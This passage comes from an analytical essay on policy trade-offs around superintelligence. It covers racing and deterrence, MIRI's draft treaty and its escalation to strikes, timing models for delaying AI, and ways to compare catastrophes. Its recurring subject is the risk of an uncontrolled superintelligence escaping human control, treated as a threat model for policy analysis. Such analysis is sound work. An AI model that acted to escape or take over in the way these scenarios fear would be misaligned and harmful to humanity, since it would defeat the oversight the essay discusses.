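The model also suggests that the inspections Hendrycks and colleagues recommend could become dangerous late in the race. Tan expects them to calm the race early on, when they would show that neither side was close to winning. Near the end, they could show one country that it was about to lose. That country might then rush to deploy an unsafe system, or attack while it still could.

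### The triple risk and ways to avoid it

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had similarly argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then the same facts that make an American project attractive also give China a reason to attack it.

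A successful strike would lower the risks of domination by a rival and loss of control, but raise the risk of war. Not racing could lower all three if the rival also held back, which would make restraint a risk-superior option. Rendall and colleagues think this option is still available, because China does not obviously act as though it is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government would have good reason to hide such a programme. But if they are right, the RAND model describes the present better than Tan's does.

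They also recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Sharing safety research would lower the risk of losing control of AI without giving anyone a new reason to attack. But a method for making AI obey its owners would also help a government that wanted to use AI for conquest.

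Some RAND researchers would rather make countries better able to survive a rival's AI breakthrough, so that they would have less reason to start a war to prevent it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, drawing on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

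This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience also addresses only the fear of domination. A country might protect its missiles and power stations well enough to resist a rival with superintelligence, but those defences would be much less useful against an uncontrolled superintelligence that could spread to computers everywhere.

Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries could see a chip factory or a huge data centre far more easily than an automated research programme, and they would have years to respond without using force. But the limit would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the United States and China would both have to accept it.

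## An enforced treaty against superintelligence

A government that fears a rival's AI project could negotiate with the rival instead of attacking it. Under an enforced treaty, countries would stop developing superintelligence, let inspectors check that they had stopped, and act together against anyone who continued. The target risk is still that somebody builds superintelligence and loses control of it. The countervailing risks are a war with a country that refuses to stop, and too much power in the hands of the countries that enforce the treaty.

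A treaty should lead to fewer wars by mistake than a stand-off based on threats of sabotage. Every member knows the limits in advance, so none is likely to cross one without realising it. If spies report something suspicious, inspectors can visit the site before anyone decides to bomb it. And because the limits apply to everyone, a country that stops has less reason to fear that its rival will race ahead. But if a government turns the inspectors away, someone still has to decide whether to use force.

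### Yudkowsky's argument

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in Time magazine that six months was far too short. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years, and that researchers could not learn from their mistakes because the first serious one would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the largest groups of AI chips, track every chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large group of chips, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to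 reduce the risk of large training runs, and that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that humanity will die out if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The book's online supplement includes MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is more cautious in tone and treats airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. But it compares the danger from a single superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. It argues for keeping force available because some governments might wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them and would not stop without a credible threat.

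### How the argument depends on the risk of extinction

If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to avoid. A nuclear war could kill billions but would probably leave survivors, so even a substantial chance of nuclear war would be better than near-certain extinction.

Most experts think extinction is much less likely than that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that many put the chance at around 10%. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated 10–25%.

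Suppose an airstrike has a 50% chance of stopping a project that would otherwise build superintelligence. The net-risk test then gives the largest increase in the risk of nuclear war that would be worth accepting.

| Chance that superintelligence causes extinction | If nuclear war is as bad as extinction | If extinction is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | Any increase |
| 20% | 10% | 50% |
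| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than nuclear war might therefore accept a large risk of war even if superintelligence had only a 10% chance of causing extinction. But the thresholds in the table are for a project that is certain to succeed. A country that defied the treaty with a few thousand chips might have only a 5% chance of building superintelligence, which would divide every threshold by 20. Even if superintelligence were 99% likely to cause extinction, the acceptable risk of war would then be only about 2.5% in the middle column and 12% in the last. Yudkowsky's premise does not justify bombing every suspicious data centre, especially in a country with nuclear weapons.

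Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade governments to halt. This is a better argument for the treaty than for the airstrikes, because a halt that every country accepts carries much less risk of war.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft agreement in November 2025. It would begin with the United States and China and later expand to as many countries as possible. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

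Developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, so the draft limits the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

| Computation used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
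| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are strict. By 2025 companies had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but developers could do little further training on them.

Members would also have to move their AI chips to declared sites that inspectors could visit. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s can realistically perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared group of chips could therefore train minor models but would find it hard to break the ban.

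At the declared sites, inspectors would watch cameras and power use, and rerun some of the work to check that operators had described it honestly. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. If inspectors could not check a site's chips, the operator would have to switch them off. New chips would be easier to track, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

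Limits on chips would not work for long if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in five years, and those 16 chips could do in three days what once took them two years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient general-purpose AI and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

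The draft deals mainly with training new models rather than using existing ones. Scher and colleagues warned that if companies trained models that could do much of AI research by themselves, inspectors would also have to check how people used those models, which would be harder and more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. If Rendall and colleagues are right that AI coding agents may have started self-reinforcing progress, a treaty signed now might need those checks.

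### From a complaint to an attack

The draft sets out how members should respond to a suspected violation:

1. A member raises its concern with the suspected country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the member can ask for a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must approve the inspection. The suspected country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.
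3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

In an emergency, a member could use force without going through the earlier steps. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker could not use it to seize territory or overthrow a government, and would have to say publicly what would make it stop attacking. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft describes such attacks as pre-emptive self-defence, but many would be preventive strikes.

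The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies, but inspectors could not establish whether the treaty had been broken. In the version that accompanies the book, a council of 15 countries approves inspections by majority vote. This removes the veto, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries vote to send inspectors into its most secret laboratories.

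The Council would review attacks only afterwards, so members could attack without its permission, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. Requiring permission first would prevent some mistaken attacks, but it would also let a Council member veto action against itself or an ally.

### Countries outside the treaty

Only members would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed country that had never joined would probably regard an airstrike on its data centres as an act of war. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or destroying its large groups of chips, and others could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions, so a determined government might ignore these rules too.

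Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could together persuade nearly every other country to join. Only members could buy AI chips or the machines to make them, which would give other governments a strong reason to sign. This seems plausible for most countries, since few can make advanced chips. But if the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would face much the same choice as under MAIM.

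Scher and colleagues mention an alternative to bombing that comes closer to a risk-superior option. American and Chinese officials could install "killswitches" that let either country permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips. Another possibility is to make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either method could stop a violator without bombing. But each government would have to give its rival the power to disable a valuable industry, and Scher and colleagues estimate that chip controls secure enough to resist a capable state are two to five years away.

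Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could leave plenty of time for diplomacy if a country broke the treaty, because rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft instead lets members keep their chips so that people can go on using AI, although a violator could then move much faster.

### Proving that nobody is cheating

Inspectors would have to show that nobody was building superintelligence anywhere, and the history of arms control suggests this would be difficult. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes talks in 1963 about a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have needed to visit the site. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable,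 not the results of technical calculations. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

Inspections are hard to agree on partly because they can reveal military and commercial secrets as well as cheating. Daley thinks AI will make this worse, since better software will help inspectors find both violations and secrets in the same records. He examines a milder agreement in which the United States and China would only declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even this might fail, because a country that expected to turn a small lead into permanent dominance would not want to give its rival any warning.

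The treaty would be much better at catching large secret projects than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s by signs such as its power use, but that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They also count on whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on its ban on research that could make small projects dangerous.

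The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how difficult this task is. It has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building a bomb, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built one, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. This is a partial success because the world has survived a few extra nuclear powers, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would not survive a single superintelligence.

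Scher and colleagues admit that the halt might not last as long as necessary. Leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk that someone else is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves. The halt could last for decades, and other dangers would continue in the meantime.

### The power of the enforcers

The draft would affect far fewer people than Bostrom's freedom tags, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. But it would let governments question researchers and punish them for working on forbidden subjects. It would also give the United States and China a veto over much of the world's AI development.

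Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the danger of lasting tyranny is greater without a treaty, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. This argument applies only if the developers can control it, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely. Still, it gives people who are less worried about extinction a separate reason to support a halt.

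The risk of abuse also depends on how long the controls last. The draft has no expiry date, and the United States and China would both have to agree before the Council could relax the limits. This protects the halt from short-term political pressure, but it would also let either country keep the limits after most others thought them unnecessary.

### Diplomacy by December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how the United States and China might work towards one in stages. By early December 2026, the two countries had taken only some of the first steps.

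| Step in MIRI's plan | Progress |
|---|---|
| A joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on vital infrastructure | An understanding about military decisions |
| A secure channel between senior officials | Agreed in September |
| Advance notice of large training runs | None announced |
| Limits on training that each side can check | None announced |

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they still agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety.

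Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Bessent used the term "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The understanding concerns the military use of AI and would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

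Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China, and the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips the same week. This fits Daley's warning that the leading country may see little reason to accept monitoring. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to create, within a year, a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries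 should agree on common standards for the most advanced AI and common ways to verify its risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

A treaty against superintelligence would need similar standards and methods, but Guterres asked for oversight rather than a ban. The American government has so far preferred a lighter approach. In September Trump brought together leading technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

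## Delaying AI while other risks continue

Even if every country accepted a treaty against superintelligence and nobody had to use force to uphold it, the delay would have a countervailing risk. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters would remain possible in the meantime, and a superintelligence that people could control might have helped to prevent them.

### State risks and step risks

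In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, so the total risk grows over time. For example, the longer countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, the more chances there are for a false alarm to start a war. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size depends mainly on how well people have prepared. Superintelligence is a step risk because most of its danger comes from the one-time transition to it.

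Waiting adds to the state risks but can lower the step risk. Binder (2021) points out in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that other technologies present the same choice. For instance, developing certain biological capabilities might increase the danger from disease for a short time but then permanently reduce it.

### When a delay is worthwhile

Suppose that all other risks of existential catastrophe add up to 0.2% a year and would end after a successful transition to superintelligence. The transition has a 10% risk of catastrophe today, but ten years of preparation would cut this to 7%. Without a delay, humanity's chance of survival is 90%. With the delay, it is 0.998¹⁰ × 0.93, or about 91.2%. The other risks create about a 2% chance of catastrophe during the ten years, so the delay improves humanity's chance of survival only if preparation brings the AI risk below about 8.2%.

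The result changes a great deal with the size of the other risks.

| Other risks per year | AI risk must fall below | Chance of survival if AI risk falls to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 9.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 88.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 84.1% |

If ten years of preparation cut the AI risk to 7%, the delay is worthwhile as long as the other risks are below about 0.33% a year.

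Binder's model gives a general rule for how long to wait. People should keep waiting as long as each year of preparation raises the chance of a successful transition by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of extinction. If other risks are b per year and preparation removes a fraction g of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to stop waiting is when the AI risk has fallen to about

b ÷ (b + g)

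In the example above, the AI risk falls by about 3.5% of its value each year, so people should wait until it reaches about 5.3%, which takes 18 years. The next table gives the best delay for other rates of progress, again starting from a 10% AI risk.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Other risks 0.1% a year | Other risks 0.2% a year | Other risks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | No delay | No delay |
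| 3.5% | 36 years | 18 years | No delay |
| 10% | 22 years | 16 years | 1 year |

Very slow progress gives people little reason to wait, and fast progress lets them finish sooner, so the longest delays come in between.

The calculation probably overstates the harm from waiting, because superintelligence might not end the other risks. If a successful transition removed only half of a 0.2% yearly risk, the harm from a delay would be no greater than in the 0.1% row of the first table. Governments could also use the extra years to reduce the other risks by ordinary means, such as better defences against pandemics.

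Binder warns that a government may be less patient than humanity as a whole should be, because it cares more about its own survival. If a government thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and the AI risk was falling by a tenth each year, it would deploy superintelligence once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Humanity, facing a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, should wait until the AI risk fell to about 2%.

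### How dangerous it is to wait

Natural disasters add almost nothing to the yearly risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Nuclear war is far more likely, but it would probably leave survivors. Tang and Kemp cite a 0.9% yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If one in 50 such wars destroyed civilisation for good, they would add an existential risk of about 0.02% a year. At that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk from 10% to just under 9.98%.

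Common estimates of AI risk, at 10% or more, are therefore much larger than most yearly risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he also thought in 2014 that the state risks of the world before superintelligence were low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a large part of why he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware.

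The same post mentions an objection based on the "Great Filter", whatever explains why astronomers see no civilisations spreading through space. The filter may be in the past, for instance if life almost never begins. But if it is still ahead, something destroys nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be a poor explanation, because it would probably spread through space itself. A filter ahead would therefore suggest that the other risks are much larger than they look, which seems to be a reason to develop AI sooner.

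In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller assumes that at most one of the two dangers seriously threatens humanity. Under that assumption, he finds that people with convincing evidence of both should possibly be more optimistic than people with convincing evidence of only one.

A hypothetical example shows how this could be true. Suppose the filter and uncontrolled AI each have a 10% chance of being the real danger, and at most one of them is. Experts' methods for detecting such dangers are equally likely to be perfect or worthless, and worthless methods amount to flipping a coin for each danger. If the experts warn only about the filter, the chance that humanity is in danger from either rises from 20% to about 43%. If they warn about both, their methods must be worthless, and the chance goes back to 20%.

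Miller's argument is about how to interpret evidence and does not by itself recommend building AI faster. The Great Filter is also a weak reason to hurry. Nobody knows whether it is ahead of us, and if almost every civilisation fails before building superintelligence, some of those that failed presumably hurried too.

### Economic growth and safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a different argument for speed. They assume that the hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per year, depends on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then means less time at each dangerous level. For example, if humanity must pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2% yearly risk and the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of survival is about 90%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is about 95%. If progress stopped for good at any level that carried some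 risk, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Wealth strengthens the effect. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and later fall as the economy grows, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to just under 66%. In their 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

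This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it applies much less to delaying one technology, because the basic result holds only if everything speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that encouraging vaccine research while discouraging work that makes viruses easier to engineer may well do more good than changing the speed of all research. Similarly, a government could delay superintelligence while other research continued.

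Their results are also less clear for step risks. If each invention carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, faster progress brings the danger forward without changing the total. If hurrying makes an invention disproportionately more dangerous, then without a policy response, faster progress raises the total risk. Superintelligence is probably an invention of the second kind, because researchers need time to learn how to control it.

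The wealth effect also depends on good policy. In a forum discussion of an earlier version of the research, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the worst risks probably come from technology rather than consumption, so a willingness to consume less might not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and a race to superintelligence looks like such a failure.

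### The interests of people alive today

Another reason to want superintelligence soon, besides avoiding extinction, is that it might cure diseases and slow or reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what would be best for people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

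He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately rather than never increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

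Delaying AI gives researchers time to make it safer, but more people die before it arrives. The table shows some of Bostrom's results for the delay that maximises life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk now 5% | AI risk now 20% | AI risk now 50% | AI risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
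| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's formula also implies how much AI risk people should accept when they stop waiting. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk is

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

With safety improving by 10% a year, this gives about 19%. The earlier calculation, which counted only a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, gave about 2% for the same rate of progress. The new figure is higher because Bostrom counts every ordinary death as a harm of waiting, and about 2.5% of people die each year in his model. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, his formula would give about 6%.

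Bostrom also considers a more detailed model in which researchers make progress on safety fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, because they can finally study the system they need to control. This favors reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AI reaches this stage in five years and has a 20% risk if nobody makes it safer. The best plan is then to pause for about nine months before using it widely. If developers could reach the same stage immediately, it would be better to do so and then pause for about 16 months.

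In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly disagrees. He objects that the model leaves out future generations, and that most people would not accept anything like a 20% risk of being killed by AI for a chance of living 1,000 years. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people.

Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his model, which he says does not by itself support any particular policy. Including them would make an enormous difference to the result. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count fully, a reduction in existential risk could justify even a very long delay. His 2026 results are a reason for haste only for someone who gives future people little weight and is fairly confident that superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives.

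### How AI affects the other risks

In the arguments for haste, superintelligence is a possible cure for other dangers, but the AI systems that come before it could make those dangers worse. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, and rivalry that could lead to a major war. An early pause could postpone these dangers along with the risk from superintelligence, in which case waiting would do less harm than the calculations indicate.

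A pause at the last moment would be different, because the dangerous systems would already exist. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the optimal pause from about nine months to under four. Under his advice, researchers may learn more per month from a nearly finished superintelligence, but the world may also be more dangerous while they study it.

A leading developer may find it easiest to pause late, since it could use its lead to take extra precautions without a treaty. Such a pause would end when a competitor caught up, so it could not become a permanent ban. But Bostrom estimates that the current lead is only a few months, much shorter than many of the delays his model recommends.

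### Whether a pause stores up progress

Another objection is that a pause might end in a dangerous leap in AI capabilities. If companies stopped training more powerful models but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could later put several years of progress into one model. Bostrom fears that this would be riskier than steady development, partly because people would have had less experience with weaker systems.

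Suppose a pause lasts three years. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, each chip would be 27 times as effective by the end. If the number of chips also doubled every year, the first training run after the pause could have the effect of 216 times as much computation (27 × 8). Without the pause, companies would have made the same gain by that date in smaller steps, which could have left more time to find problems along the way. In the original ten-year example, the delay would no longer be worthwhile if the leap raised the final AI risk from 7% to 8.5%.

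Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better methods have contributed more than computing power to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A pause that limited only chips could therefore let most of the progress keep accumulating. But Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Limiting chips should therefore also slow the discovery of better methods.

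OpenAI may offer a small example of stored progress. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. The forum user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could use two years of research and a large stock of chips at once.

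If gw is right, stored progress can produce a leap. But OpenAI never stopped its research or its purchases of chips, and other companies kept releasing stronger models in the meantime. A halt that also banned research into more efficient AI and better chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would, should store up less progress, though factories could keep making chips. The explanation is also uncertain, and gw presents it as the default rather than as established fact.

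Some AI companies now support slowing down in a way that might limit such leaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive has called for companies to coordinate their pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours using pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan describes the proposal in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as one in which companies would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

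A limit on pretraining loss, unlike a limit on computing power, would cover improvements from better methods as well as from more chips. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so companies could stay within the limit and still make their models much more capable.

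## Comparing and adding unlike catastrophes

Binder's model of delay compares war, disease and superintelligence only by humanity's chance of survival. Many trade-offs involve harms that this measure leaves out. A nuclear war might kill billions of people but leave survivors who rebuild, while a world tyranny might kill far fewer and last for centuries. The first example of the net-risk test ignored such differences and treated the risks as independent and their probabilities as known.

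### How the measure of severity changes the answer

Analysts can measure a catastrophe by how many people it kills, by the chance that civilisation never recovers, or by how much of its future humanity loses. The choice of measure matters when comparing, for example, an attack and a surveillance system that would each lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. The attack would raise the risk of nuclear war by three points, and the surveillance system would raise the risk of a world tyranny by three.

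Suppose the war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, with a 2% chance that the survivors never rebuild. Suppose the tyranny would kill 800 million and has a 50% chance of being permanent. That death toll is 10% of the world's people, roughly the share of its own population that Maoist China killed, by Caplan's figures. For the last row of the table, also assume that a future under permanent tyranny is half as good as a free one.

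| Measure of severity | Effect of the attack | Effect of the surveillance system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 70 million more | 56 million fewer |
| Chance that humanity never recovers | 0.94 points lower | 0.5 points higher |
| Expected share of the future lost | 0.94 points lower | 0.25 points lower |

A government that wants to minimize deaths should build the surveillance system and call off the attack, while one that wants to avoid permanent loss should do the opposite, even though they agree on every probability. Both options look worthwhile on the third measure, but that depends on how bad life under the tyranny would be. If it were worse than extinction, as Caplan suggests it might be, the surveillance system would fail on this measure too.

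Parfit's argument about extinction is the usual reason for comparing catastrophes by more than their death tolls. A war that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the last 1% would add only 80 million. Parfit thought the loss of the last 1% would matter far more, because it would end a civilisation that is only a few thousand years old and could last vastly longer.

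Some arithmetic shows what his conclusion depends on. A steady population of 8 billion people who each live 80 years has 100 million births a year, or 100 trillion over a million years. If q is the chance that the survivors of the 99% war fully recover, the expected losses are

from peace to the 99% war: 7.92 billion + (1 − q) × 100 trillion

from the 99% war to extinction: 80 million + q × 100 trillion

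The deaths in the war itself hardly affect either total. If q, the chance of recovery, is above about 50%, Parfit is right that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war. At 90%, it is nine times as large. If recovery is unlikely, most of the loss comes with the 99% war, so Baum and Barrett's doubts about the survivors bear directly on Parfit's conclusion.

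Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* turned this kind of reasoning into a rule called "maxipok". The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. It corresponds to the second row of the table. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. Applied literally, it would be harsh, because it treats permanent tyranny and extinction as equally bad and gives no weight to 5 billion deaths if humanity later recovers.

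### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that a policy based on the loss of future generations would demand too much of people alive today. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do.

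They consider a ten-year American programme costing up to $400 billion, which would include vaccines, detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the programme would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
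2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and loses 7% of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight. The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by saying that preventing a catastrophe in one in 1,000 worlds like ours is a modest goal. They think 0.5 points is more realistic.

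They also argue that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the distant future. This is plausible when a measure only costs money, because the same vaccines and detectors look good on either view. It is less plausible when a measure trades one catastrophe for another. By deaths alone, extinction is only 1.6 times as bad as a war that kills 5 billion of 8 billion people. Discounting removes nearly all the weight of the distant future, since at 3% a year a death 500 years from now counts for less than one two-millionth of a death today. The attack in the table would therefore fail a cost-benefit test and pass Bostrom's, and a government would have to choose between the two tests.

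### Why risks do not simply add up

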